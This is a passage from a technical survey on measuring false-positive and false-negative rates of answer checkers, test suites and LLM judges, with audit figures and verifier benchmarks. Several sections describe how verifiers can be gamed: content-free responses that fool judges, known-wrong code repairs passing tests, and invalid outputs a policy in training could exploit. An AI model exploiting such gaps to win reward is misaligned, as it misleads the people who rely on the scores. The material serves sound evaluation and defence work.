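Writing the reference solution twice can catch programming mistakes but not a misreading of the source that both versions share. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested language models on calculations that medical physicists do, such as the thickness of a radiation barrier. The reference answers came from code that implements the official protocols. A second implementation agreed with it on all 60,000 items tested, but both followed the same specification. After running the models, Nusrat read the official report on shielding and found two points that the test items misstated or left open. The grader had marked only nine of the four best models' answers wrong, and four of those nine had followed the report.

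Sometimes experts can't agree on what the reference should be. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, pairs of experts agreed only 57.8% of the time on how to interpret 30 columns of data with doubtful reference values. The team removed those columns from the benchmark's total of 2,494.

### Answer matching mostly rejects right work

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, audited three widely used checkers for mathematical answers. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets, collected two responses per question from several models, and had GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference answer. Two human annotators labeled 1,000 of the examples, including some from a general-science dataset, and agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.93. The table shows results for responses from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and averages the mathematics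 figures over the four datasets.

| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Answers that pass are nearly always right, but the checkers reject between 7% and 14% of right answers in mathematics and about half or more in general science, where answers take more varied forms. VERL's checker does worst because it mainly compares text character by character. The other two can interpret mathematical notation, but they still miss some equivalences. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference was π/4. The problem also grows as models improve. The Hugging Face checker had lower recall on responses from the stronger reasoning models than on those from weaker ones.

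With a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.99, the false-positive rate is about 3.6% if 80% of all answers are right, but only about 0.2% if 20% are. Huang and colleagues' labels also record agreement with the reference, so an answer that matches a wrong reference counts as right.

*TinyV* examined only rejected responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept the 226,000 that presented a final answer in the required format but failed Prime Verifier, a popular checker. Two language models then reviewed these responses. The researchers counted a response as a false negative only if both models considered it right, as they did for 87,000 responses, or 38.5%. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and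 an inequality in the other.

The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 responses and found one that was wrong. That check supports the count of false negatives but can't reveal right answers that one of the two models missed, so 38.5% may be too low. A rough calculation gives a lower bound for the checker's false-negative rate. At four responses per problem, there were about a million responses, of which about 774,000 were not in the rejected set. Even if the checker had accepted all of those and all were right, it would have rejected 87,000 of 861,000 right responses, or about 10%, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' figures.

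Checkers for more complex work can err in the same direction. The software-revival study found 28 defects in its own checkers, of which 24 caused false negatives and two caused false positives.

### Tests mostly accept wrong work

A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tested. Zhang measured how often this happens on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. A task's "leakiness" is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. Overall leakiness was the 15.3% reported earlier, but about two thirds of the tasks showed none.

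A task with no measured leak may still have one. If only four of the 16 programs pass the original tests and all four also pass the extra ones, the task's true leakiness could be as high as 60%. Programs that the model wrote later, during training, exposed leaks in 74 tasks that had shown no leaks in the first audit.

Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, either. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main training runs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, using written rules that a human adjudicator had approved. Of these, 1,342 (48%) were wrong. In the other cases, the extra test was faulty or used an invalid input, the program followed a different but acceptable convention, or the program ran out of time. Because the programs cluster by task, the 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%. The estimate also depends on the rules, since it started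 at 69% and fell as Zhang found more reasons to excuse a failure.

If the same proportion applied to the first audit, about 7% of the programs accepted by the original tests would be wrong, half of what the raw comparison suggests. Zhang didn't inspect programs that passed both sets, so the count excludes errors that neither set catches. Replacing the original tests with the extra ones would also introduce false negatives wherever the extra tests are faulty.

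Larger programming tasks have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, in which an automated attacker found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure measures how many tasks have an exploitable gap in their tests, not how often ordinary wrong repairs pass. When language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, so evaluators can't infer it from the type of checker alone.

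### Finding false negatives by rewriting a right answer

Expert labels are scarce, but evaluators can create some test cases whose labels are certain. If ½ is the right answer and a checker is meant to accept both fractions and decimals, then rejecting 0.5 is a false negative, and no expert has to confirm it. This is a form of *metamorphic testing*, in which a tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output.

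*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied the method to four checkers, starting from 4,990 reference answers. The audit used 43 kinds of change, only some of which preserve the meaning, and produced 307,420 verdicts. The table shows how many of the equivalent rewrites each checker accepted. Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker from the earlier audit, appears twice, once configured to read LaTeX, the usual code for typesetting mathematics, and once to read plain expressions.

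| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| String, numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions it couldn't parse |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

Most of the failures have more to do with formatting than with mathematics. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration, which accepts ½ but rejects the same fraction followed by a period. These faults are easy to fix once someone knows about them. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on half of all rewrites, so readers can't reproduce a paper's scores if it names the library but not the configuration.

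Xin distinguishes between rejecting an answer and failing to process it. The checker in the second row gave a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites, but all of those verdicts were correct, so its programmers need to fix the parser, not the comparison. The distinction matters even more for wrong answers, because a checker that crashes on all of them would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

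A rewrite tests a checker fairly only if the checker is supposed to handle that form. Xin scored each checker on the forms it is said to support, so the four percentages cover overlapping but not identical sets of rewrites. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, the acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%.

These percentages come from Xin's rewrites, so they aren't false-negative rates for real model outputs. In Huang and colleagues' audit, Math-Verify had a recall of 0.93 on real outputs, well above its acceptance rate in either configuration here. Awkward forms are less common in model outputs than in Xin's rewrites. To estimate the false-negative rate from rewrites, evaluators would also need to know how often the model writes each form.

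### Finding false positives by generating wrong answers

Evaluators can also alter a right answer so that it's certainly wrong, or write a wrong one from scratch, and see whether the checker accepts it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* calls this verifier *fuzzing*, after testing software with large numbers of unusual inputs. One of its checkers was deliberately given a common fault: it accepted the first number that matched. It passed 100 of 120 wrong mathematics outputs. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced that to 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

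The study also ran Math-Verify on 60 wrong outputs. Math-Verify accepted all ten in which the right value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer, and it accepted none of the other 50. The overall acceptance rate of 17% depends on how many outputs of each kind the evaluators chose to generate. If half of the set had been of the first kind, the rate would have been 50%. Results for each kind of error are therefore more informative than the total.

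Xin's wrong answers revealed a fault that an average would also hide. The checker in the second row of the table above, which has a relative tolerance of 0.01%, rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall false-positive rate on these answers was 16%, which is just the share of them with references of 10,000 or more.

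For professional work, the most useful wrong answers come from mistakes that practitioners make. Nusrat listed 97 of these mistakes, such as leaving out the correction for a patient's distance from the radiation source, and wrote code that calculates the answer each would produce. These answers can be used to test whether a tolerance is narrow enough to catch the mistake. In one example, leaving out the distance correction changes the result by 3%, which MedPhysBench's 1% tolerance catches but the environmental-science study's 5% tolerance would miss.

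### Both methods applied to the tram check

Suppose that the reference value is a 4.1% rise and the script accepts anything from 4.018% to 4.182%. It takes the first number followed by a percent sign in the report's conclusion, and the task didn't ask for a particular format. An evaluator might generate these cases:

| Generated conclusion | Correct label | Script's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The tram raised prices by 4.10%" | Right | Accepts |
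| "The tram raised prices by 4.1 percent" | Right | Rejects (false negative) |
| "Prices rose by a fraction of 0.041 because of the tram" | Right | Rejects (false negative) |
| "The tram lowered prices by 4.1%" | Wrong | Accepts (false positive) |
| "Prices rose 4.1% citywide and 1.2% because of the tram" | Wrong | Accepts (false positive) |
| 9.6%, from an analysis that ignores the citywide rise | Wrong | Rejects |
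| 4.15%, from an analysis that includes sales between relatives | Wrong | Accepts (false positive) |

A programmer can fix the first four errors by improving how the script reads a conclusion. The last is harder to fix because sales between relatives, which are often below market price and don't belong in the data, barely change the estimate here. A tolerance of 1% would catch the mistake, but it would also reject a sound analysis that treats extreme prices differently and arrives at 4.04%. Because the flawed estimate is closer to the reference of 4.1%, any tolerance with equal margins on both sides that accepts the sound estimate also accepts the flawed one.

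The remedy is to change the task. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) keeps a problem in its harder tier only if every known shortcut changes at least one answer by more than ten times the tolerance, and every reasonable reading of the question gives answers within a third of the tolerance. By that standard, a known mistake in the tram task must move the estimate by more than 20%, and legitimate choices can move it by no more than about 0.7%. The task writers could add more sales between relatives to the data and specify how to treat extreme prices.

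### What generated cases can't show

Both methods find only the errors that someone thought to generate. If nobody includes "4,1 %", which is how many Europeans would write 4.1%, the audit won't reveal that the script misreads it. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports its checker's error rates against two standards. Measured against predefined labels, the checker accepted three of 800 wrong outputs (0.4%) and rejected six of 400 right ones (1.5%). Both rates were 2.0% when measured against the judgments of human annotators who saw neither those labels nor the checker's verdicts.

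Expert labels on real outputs are therefore necessary for both accepted and rejected work. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, using checkers written by another language model. An author with graduate training reviewed 177 of the trained model's outputs and confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. Calculating the checker's false-negative rate from these figures also requires knowing how often it accepts and rejects. If it accepted half of all outputs, the rate would be about 3%. If it accepted only one in ten, the same 2.6% error among rejections (2 of 76) would apply to many more outputs, and the false-negative rate would be about 19%.

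A checker that passes every generated test may still be checking the wrong thing. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) had models write programs to analyze electricity grids. Their checker accepts a program if it runs and its final number matches the reference. They compared two ways of assisting the models and reviewed cases in which the program passed under both, so the checker scored the two methods equally on these cases. Engineering review confirmed that the program performed the requested analysis in 88% of these cases with one method and 66% with the other. By the reviewers' standard, 12% and 34% of these accepted programs were false positives.

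Rewriting right answers or generating wrong ones would not have revealed this, because the numbers in those programs were correct. Formal proof has the same limit. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

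## Measuring the judge

Evaluators measure the tram judge by running it on the expert-labeled reports and counting false positives and false negatives separately for each criterion. At the criterion level, a false positive is a criterion that the judge marks as met when the expert does not.

### Fixing the setup

A judge's error rates apply only to the combination of model, prompt and evidence that was tested, so evaluators have to hold all three fixed and report them with the result. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents operating a simulated iPhone, shows how much the model matters. Six judges saw the same 128 agent runs and decided whether each task had succeeded. Their kappa against human annotators ranged from 0.51 for GPT-5.4 to 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.77, so the larger model from the same company was the worse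 judge. Changing the prompt made less difference in a test by Tkachenko and colleagues. When they replaced their own prompt with ProfBench's, GPT-5 mini's kappa against the experts fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

Evaluators also need to count the outputs for which the judge returns no usable verdict. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against checklists of ten claims each. Zhu had built every answer from a known subset of the claims, often replacing a missing claim with a similar but different sentence, so the correct labels were certain. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, but that figure excludes 30 answers for which its reply was unusable. Counting all the missing verdicts as errors would raise the rate to 18.3%.

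### How a good average hides a useless criterion

Suppose the tram rubric has ten criteria and experts have labeled 100 reports on each. Nine criteria are simple, such as whether the report states which years the sales cover. The tenth is whether the method suits the data, and the judge passes every report on it.

| | Nine simple criteria | "The method suits the data" | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
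| Met, according to experts | 630 | 80 | 710 |
| Of these, judge rejects | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Not met, according to experts | 270 | 20 | 290 |
| Of these, judge accepts | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Agreement | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 100% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Youden's J | 0.95 | 0 | 0.89 |

The judge agrees with the experts 96% of the time overall, and even its pooled J of 0.89 looks good, although its verdicts on the tenth criterion carry no information.

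Zhu's judge had a milder form of this problem. It marked 10.4% of absent claims as present and only 0.1% of present claims as absent. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Each line had about 14 verdicts, so the judge was wrong more than a third of the time on those five. If about 45% of the claims on those lines were absent, as in the whole set, it marked over three quarters of the absent ones as present. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates for every checklist line, which also shows the rubric's writers which lines to rewrite.

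Many rubrics have criteria written for a single task, so each criterion has too few labels to estimate its own error rates. Evaluators can instead group criteria by what the judge has to do. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with annotators on none of 27 criteria about taps and selections, 11.5% of 270 about opening an app, and 15.1% of 166 about what the agent reported to the user. With only 27 verdicts, zero disagreements is still compatible with a true error rate of about 12%. None of these figures separates false positives from false negatives.

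Expert material tends to be harder to judge. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) compared several judges with human labels on 500 science and mathematics prompts and 500 general ones. The judges' average area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.768 on the science and mathematics prompts and 0.811 on the general ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUC equals (1 + J) / 2, so these averages are equivalent to a J of 0.54 and 0.62.

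### Finding the source of an error

A judge can misread the output, lack the evidence it needs, or be given a criterion too vague to apply. Suppose the tram judge wrongly accepts the method in 20 reports. The evaluators run the judge again several times, and it rejects four of those methods on most runs, so the original four verdicts were random slips. They then also give it the analysis code, and it rejects nine more, which means it had lacked evidence. When more experts label the remaining seven, they disagree on three, so the criterion is probably too vague. In the last four, the judge consistently misreads a report that the experts find clear.

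**Repeat runs** reveal random misreadings. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, tested an agentic judge on 109 criteria. For each criterion, the task's author adapted a correct solution into two spreadsheets, one that clearly met the criterion and one with a deliberate violation. Over three runs on each spreadsheet, the judge missed 11 of 327 violations (3.4%) and wrongly flagged one of 327 clean cases (0.3%). (The benchmark counts a violation as the positive case, so its "false negatives" are false positives in this report.) The judge was right in all three runs on 207 of the 218 spreadsheets and in two of the three on another 10, so a majority vote would have been wrong on only one spreadsheet.

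A judge can also make the same mistake on every run. In eight runs on ProfBench, GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria, although its kappa against the experts was only 0.58. Most of its disagreements with the experts must have been the same in every run, so repeating the runs would not have exposed them. Planted violations can expose such mistakes, because the evaluators know that the criterion is clear and that the evidence is present. One violation per criterion, as in *MBABench-2.0*, can show that a judge fails to apply a criterion at all, but it can't provide an error rate for that criterion.

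Giving the judge **added evidence** shows whether it had enough to begin with. This matters most for judges that gather evidence themselves. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of such judges, sorts their failures into four kinds: making no tool call where one was needed, choosing the wrong tool, misinterpreting a tool's output, and reasoning badly from accurate evidence. In the first two, the judge never obtains the evidence it needs.

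Jang and colleagues compared two ways of showing GPT-5.4 Mini an agent's run. In the first, the judge saw one screenshot at a time, and a criterion counted as met if the judge marked it as met at any step. In the second, the judge saw the whole run at once. Four annotators split the 128 runs and labeled 1,094 criteria, 67% of them as met. Jang and colleagues published the false-positive counts for both methods and the false-negative count for the whole-run method. The other figures in the table follow from those counts, the share of criteria met, and the published accuracy.

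| What the judge saw | False positives | False-positive rate | False negatives | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 188 | 52% | about 20 | 3% |
| The whole run | 79 | 22% | 69 | 9% |

Showing the judge the whole run more than halved the false positives but increased the false negatives. However, the evidence was not the only difference between the two judges. The step-by-step judge accepted a criterion after a single positive verdict, which gave it many chances to err. If it had an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting a criterion at each step, it would do so at least once in about half of all 34-step runs, roughly the average length for this agent. It also read the agent's own reasoning, which may have persuaded it. A cleaner test would add evidence and keep everything else the same, including the rule for combining verdicts.

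When experts disagree on the same criterion, that suggests its wording is vague. On *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several model judges graded responses to 101 tasks. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589, while o4-mini and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.603 and 0.605 against the experts. The models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so the disagreement may come more from the criteria than from the judges. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) found the same pattern on 4,052 verdicts about financial research reports. Three analysts, each with about ten years' experience, had an average kappa of 0.622 with one another and 0.694 with a panel of three models.

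*BLUEX v2* (2026) compared a model judge, Sabiá, with two human reviewers on 200 criterion verdicts for open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, but Sabiá reached only 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. Since the reviewers applied the criteria consistently, vague wording explains little of the gap, and the judge is the more likely cause.

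These comparisons are more useful when made separately for each type of criterion than for a whole benchmark. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tests whether models ask the right clarifying questions about computational-science problems. Its judges agreed least with human raters on the measures where the raters disagreed most with one another. On one of those measures, detecting inconsistencies in 40 cases, kappa was below 0.2.

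Low agreement between judges can also mean that the task is open to interpretation. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), models' verdicts correlated at about 0.9 when the models looked for errors planted in a review, but only at 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide without an answer key whether a criticism was valid. High agreement doesn't show that experts would find the criteria clear. On *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 agreed with one another about scientific visualizations more than the 12 human experts did. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying vague rubrics without consulting human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with humans. Evaluators who rewrite a criterion therefore also have to test the new wording against expert judgment.

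### Responses that a random sample misses

A judge may have a serious weakness that ordinary outputs rarely trigger. If one output in 1,000 is blank or has no relevant content, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The weakness still matters because such outputs may become more common once a policy is rewarded for them.

Evaluators should therefore add empty and content-free responses to the test set. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and one of ten very short responses that contained no answer. The table shows how often the judges accepted these responses on a dataset of questions from many subjects, averaged over the ten.

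| Judge | Content-free responses accepted |
|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% |
| o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current judges. Larger models are not necessarily more reliable, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. Testing a judge on a single response of this kind isn't enough, because GPT-4o accepted some of the ten less than 1% of the time and another 29% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

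No expert has to label a blank tram report, because it can't contain a suitable method. Evaluators can also include reports about a different city and reports with the analysis removed. They should publish these results separately from the ordinary false-positive rate, because a combined rate would depend on how many such reports they chose to add.

A blank report can meet some criteria. It does avoid printing the sellers' names, for example, so a judge that marks this criterion as met is correct, and the fault lies with the rubric for giving credit for it. Tkachenko and colleagues built a rubric-writing system that removes criteria a model thinks an evasive or weak response could satisfy. Evaluators can find the same fault in rubrics written by hand by grading content-free responses, if they check the total score as well as the individual verdicts.

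### Whether judges lean toward accepting

Several measurements suggest that judges are too lenient. Jain and colleagues' judges accepted most of the invalid feedback on students' programs. GPT-4o-mini made more false positives than false negatives in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, and false positives were also the most common error on *BLUEX v2*. A jury of models was much more lenient than two subject-matter experts for *AnalyticsGPT* (2026), a system that answers questions about research publications.

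Other judges have been too strict, including some that graded scientific work. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 565 data-analysis tasks built from scientific code repositories. GPT-5.2 checked whether the output files of each task's reference solution were complete and plausible. One of the researchers independently labeled 52 of these outputs, and all four disagreements were false negatives, meaning that GPT-5.2 rejected acceptable outputs. The published precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.87 imply that 31 outputs were acceptable and 21 were not, which gives a false-negative rate of 13% (95% interval: 5% to 29%). The false-positive rate was zero, but with only 21 unacceptable outputs it could be as high as 15%. The prompt may explain some of the strictness, since it told the judge to pass a task only if every requested file was present and valid. The judge also had a narrower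 job than deciding whether an analysis is sound, and it checked reference outputs rather than a policy's work.

Judges were much stricter than domain experts in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). Three experts assessed each of 100 samples of AI-written research plans, and the paper compared three judges with the experts' majority vote on each criterion. On plans from the newly trained model, the judges rejected between 55% and 71% of the criteria that the experts considered met. A majority vote of the three judges still rejected 65%, so the judges largely shared this strictness. The paper suggests that judges and experts treat partly met criteria differently. The experts may also have missed some failures that the judges caught, as Rosset and colleagues' annotators did.

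The table compares these results with those from Zhu's checklists and *iOSWorld*.

| Judge | Verdicts measured | Source | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claims in science answers | Zhu | 10% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Criteria in phone tasks | Jang and colleagues | 22% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Success of whole phone tasks | Jang and colleagues | 1% | 52% |
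| GPT-5.2 | Data-analysis output files | Moussa and colleagues | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Criteria in research plans | *Training AI Co-Scientists* | 11% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Criteria in research plans | *Training AI Co-Scientists* | 4% | 66% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | Criteria in research plans | *Training AI Co-Scientists* | 5% | 71% |

Raw error counts can hide the direction of a judge's bias. Jang and colleagues saw no strong bias in GPT-5.4 Mini's 79 false positives and 69 false negatives. But about twice as many criteria were met as unmet, so the judge was more than twice as likely to pass an unmet criterion as to fail a met one.

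Judges are also often stricter than humans when they score on a scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared five judges with human labels on seven sets of criteria scored this way, and the judge's average score was lower than the human average in 31 of the 35 comparisons.

Whether a judge makes more false positives or more false negatives can depend on the model, even when the task and the prompt stay the same. On whole phone tasks, GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 27 runs and wrongly passed one, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini wrongly failed eight and passed six. It can also depend on the type of task. All three of GPT-5.4 Mini's errors on tasks within a single app were false positives, and all five of its errors on tasks across several apps were false negatives. Those counts are too small to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to measure the false positive and false negative rates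 separately for each type of task.

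## Verifier benchmarks released since 2025

A *verifier benchmark* is a fixed set of outputs with trusted labels. Evaluators run a verifier on the outputs and compare its verdicts with the labels to calculate its error rates, without recruiting their own experts. Since 2025, several research groups have released such benchmarks, mostly to test the verifiers that supply rewards in reinforcement learning.

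In most verifier benchmarks released since 2025, the verifier receives a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and decides whether the response reaches the reference answer. Two unrelated benchmarks of this kind have the same name. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers reasoning problems and has a harder companion set, VerifyBench-Hard. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers four sciences. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a third benchmark called SCI-VerifyBench, mistakenly attributes each VerifyBench to the other's authors. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VerifierBench and a family of models trained to check answers.

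Two newer benchmarks label individual criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) covers instruction following in chat. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which covers long research reports and the work of coding agents. CUAVerifierBench, from Rosset and colleagues, labels whole runs of web-browsing agents.

| Benchmark | Domain | Items | Who labeled | What the label covers | Main metric |
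|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | Mathematics, logic, general reasoning | 2,000 | Students who research language models | Answer | Accuracy |
| VerifyBench-Hard (Yan and colleagues) | Same | 1,000 | Same | Answer | Accuracy |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology | 4,000 | Subject experts | Answer | Accuracy, recall |
| VerifierBench (Liu and colleagues) | Mathematics, science, knowledge, reasoning | 2,817 | Annotators, with expert review | Answer | Accuracy, F1 |
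| SCI-VerifyBench (Zheng and colleagues) | Four sciences, general questions | 2,500 | University graduates | Answer | Accuracy |
| *RubricEval* | Instruction following | 3,486 | Limited human annotation | Criterion | Accuracy |
| RuVerBench (Peng and colleagues) | Research reports, coding runs | 2,458 | Hired annotators and an internal team | Criterion | Balanced accuracy |
| CUAVerifierBench (Rosset and colleagues) | Web-browsing runs | 246 | In-house experts, outside annotators | Whole run | Kappa, error rates |

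As in Huang and colleagues' audit, the answer-level labels record only whether a response matches the reference. A student can often judge this match without being able to solve the problem.

### The two VerifyBenches

Yan and colleagues took questions from 41 datasets and had 22 models answer them. Llama-3.3-70B marked the responses, and at least two annotators then checked its marks on each question. The final set has one right and one wrong response to each of 1,000 questions, divided equally among those with numerical, mathematical-expression, multiple-choice and text answers. Seeing Llama's marks may have biased the annotators toward agreeing with it, but they can't have just copied its marks, since Llama scored only 83% on the finished benchmark.

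The best judge, gpt-oss-120b, had an accuracy of 95.9%. With equal numbers of right and wrong responses, accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2, so its J was 0.92. J doesn't show which errors it made. It could have accepted 8% of the wrong responses and rejected none of the right ones, or the reverse. If it graded a policy that is right 5% of the time, its precision would be 39% in the first case and 100% in the second.

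Math-Verify, the answer checker from the earlier audits, scored 67%. If it accepted no wrong responses, it must have rejected about two thirds of the right ones. It did much better on numeric answers (86%) than on multiple-choice (55%) or text answers (52%), which a parser for mathematical notation isn't built to handle.

Yan and colleagues also tested the judges without reference answers, and accuracy fell by 6 to 19 points for all but the smallest. Qwen3-32B, for example, dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%. A judge grading a tram report has no reference answer for the criterion "the method suits the data", so scores above 90% on answer matching are weak evidence of how well it will grade that criterion.

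Li and colleagues collected university-level and competition questions and had one model, QwQ-32B, write a long response to each. Two annotators and a reviewer labeled every response. The evaluators then tested verifiers on either the extracted answer or the whole response, with an output limit of either 8 or about 4,000 tokens. Verifiers that reason before answering returned no valid verdict within 8 tokens.

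Only accuracy and recall were published, but both error rates can be calculated from them once the number of right answers is known. Recall is the number of right answers the verifier accepted divided by the total number of right answers. Since both counts must be whole numbers, the published figures can be used to infer the totals. They are consistent with 362 right answers in mathematics and 876 in physics, out of about 1,000 answers each. The table applies those totals to a specialized verifier, xVerify-8B, and a general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both received the whole response and could produce long outputs.

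| | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, mathematics | 82% | 4% | 44% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, mathematics | 72% | 31% | 21% | 0.47 |
| xVerify-8B, physics | 93% | 8% | 7% | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, physics | 97% | 24% | 1% | 0.76 |

In physics, the general model is more accurate even though it accepts three times as many of the wrong answers. Nearly nine in ten physics answers are right, so leniency costs little, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 88%. These rates are approximate, because the paper's tables contain some inconsistencies. (The recall figures for two other verifiers trade places between tables.)

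### Items kept because verifiers disagreed

Ordinary responses are too easy to grade to distinguish good verifiers from very good ones, so benchmark designers look for responses on which verifiers disagree. For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues had five strong judge models grade about 1.45 million responses and kept only those on which the models split three to two. Annotators labeled a sample of these without seeing any model's verdict.

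This method limits the five judges' average accuracy to between 40% and 60%, however good they are, because either two or three of the five are right on every item kept. The same judges averaged 91% on the ordinary VerifyBench. On VerifyBench-Hard they averaged 61%, slightly over the limit, probably because judges don't give identical verdicts when run again. The 39% error rate on VerifyBench-Hard applies only to disputed responses, which may be a tiny fraction of what a policy generates.

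The selection also changed the class balance. Of the 1,000 responses, 709 are wrong, so a verifier that rejects everything scores 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%. Math-Verify scored 76.0%, which is higher than its score on the easier set. If it again accepted no wrong responses, it accepted only 51 of the 291 right ones.

Liu and colleagues filtered more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models in stages. They first discarded the responses on which three small Qwen models (and, for mathematics, Math-Verify) agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest several times with different prompts. Responses it judged consistently went into the training data for CompassVerifier. Human annotators labeled those it judged inconsistently, which made up most of the test set.

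VerifierBench labels about 7% of its items "invalid", a third class that covers faulty questions and responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. General models such as GPT-4o were much worse at recognizing this class than the other two. Liu and colleagues argue that it should be treated separately because a policy in training could exploit a verifier that overlooks invalid responses. Their main results nevertheless count "invalid" as wrong, so only the three-way scores show this weakness.

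The annotators also wrote down their reasons, which the researchers sorted into more than 30 recurring causes of error. For example, judges accept any equivalent formula even when the task is to simplify an expression. A checker that tests only for mathematical equivalence would make the same mistake.

SCI-VerifyBench has 350 real responses and 150 synthetic ones for each of its five subjects. A model wrote the synthetic responses as equivalent forms of the reference answer. As in Xin's audit of checkers, these mainly test for false negatives, but the rewrites involve science as well as notation, such as factoring a formula or expanding it as a series. GPT-5 scored below 50% on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. Zheng and colleagues selected items on which five models disagreed, and favored those where the models' verdicts conflicted with the experts'. The result therefore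 shows that GPT-5 has trouble with some equivalent forms, but not how often it rejects right answers in practice.

Zheng and colleagues ran the same verifiers on all three difficult sets. Their results date from September 2025, before the release of today's leading models.

| Accuracy | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 90.4% | 84.9% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 93.0% | 90.3% | 86.3% |
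| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.9% | 88.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% | 85.2% | 75.0% |

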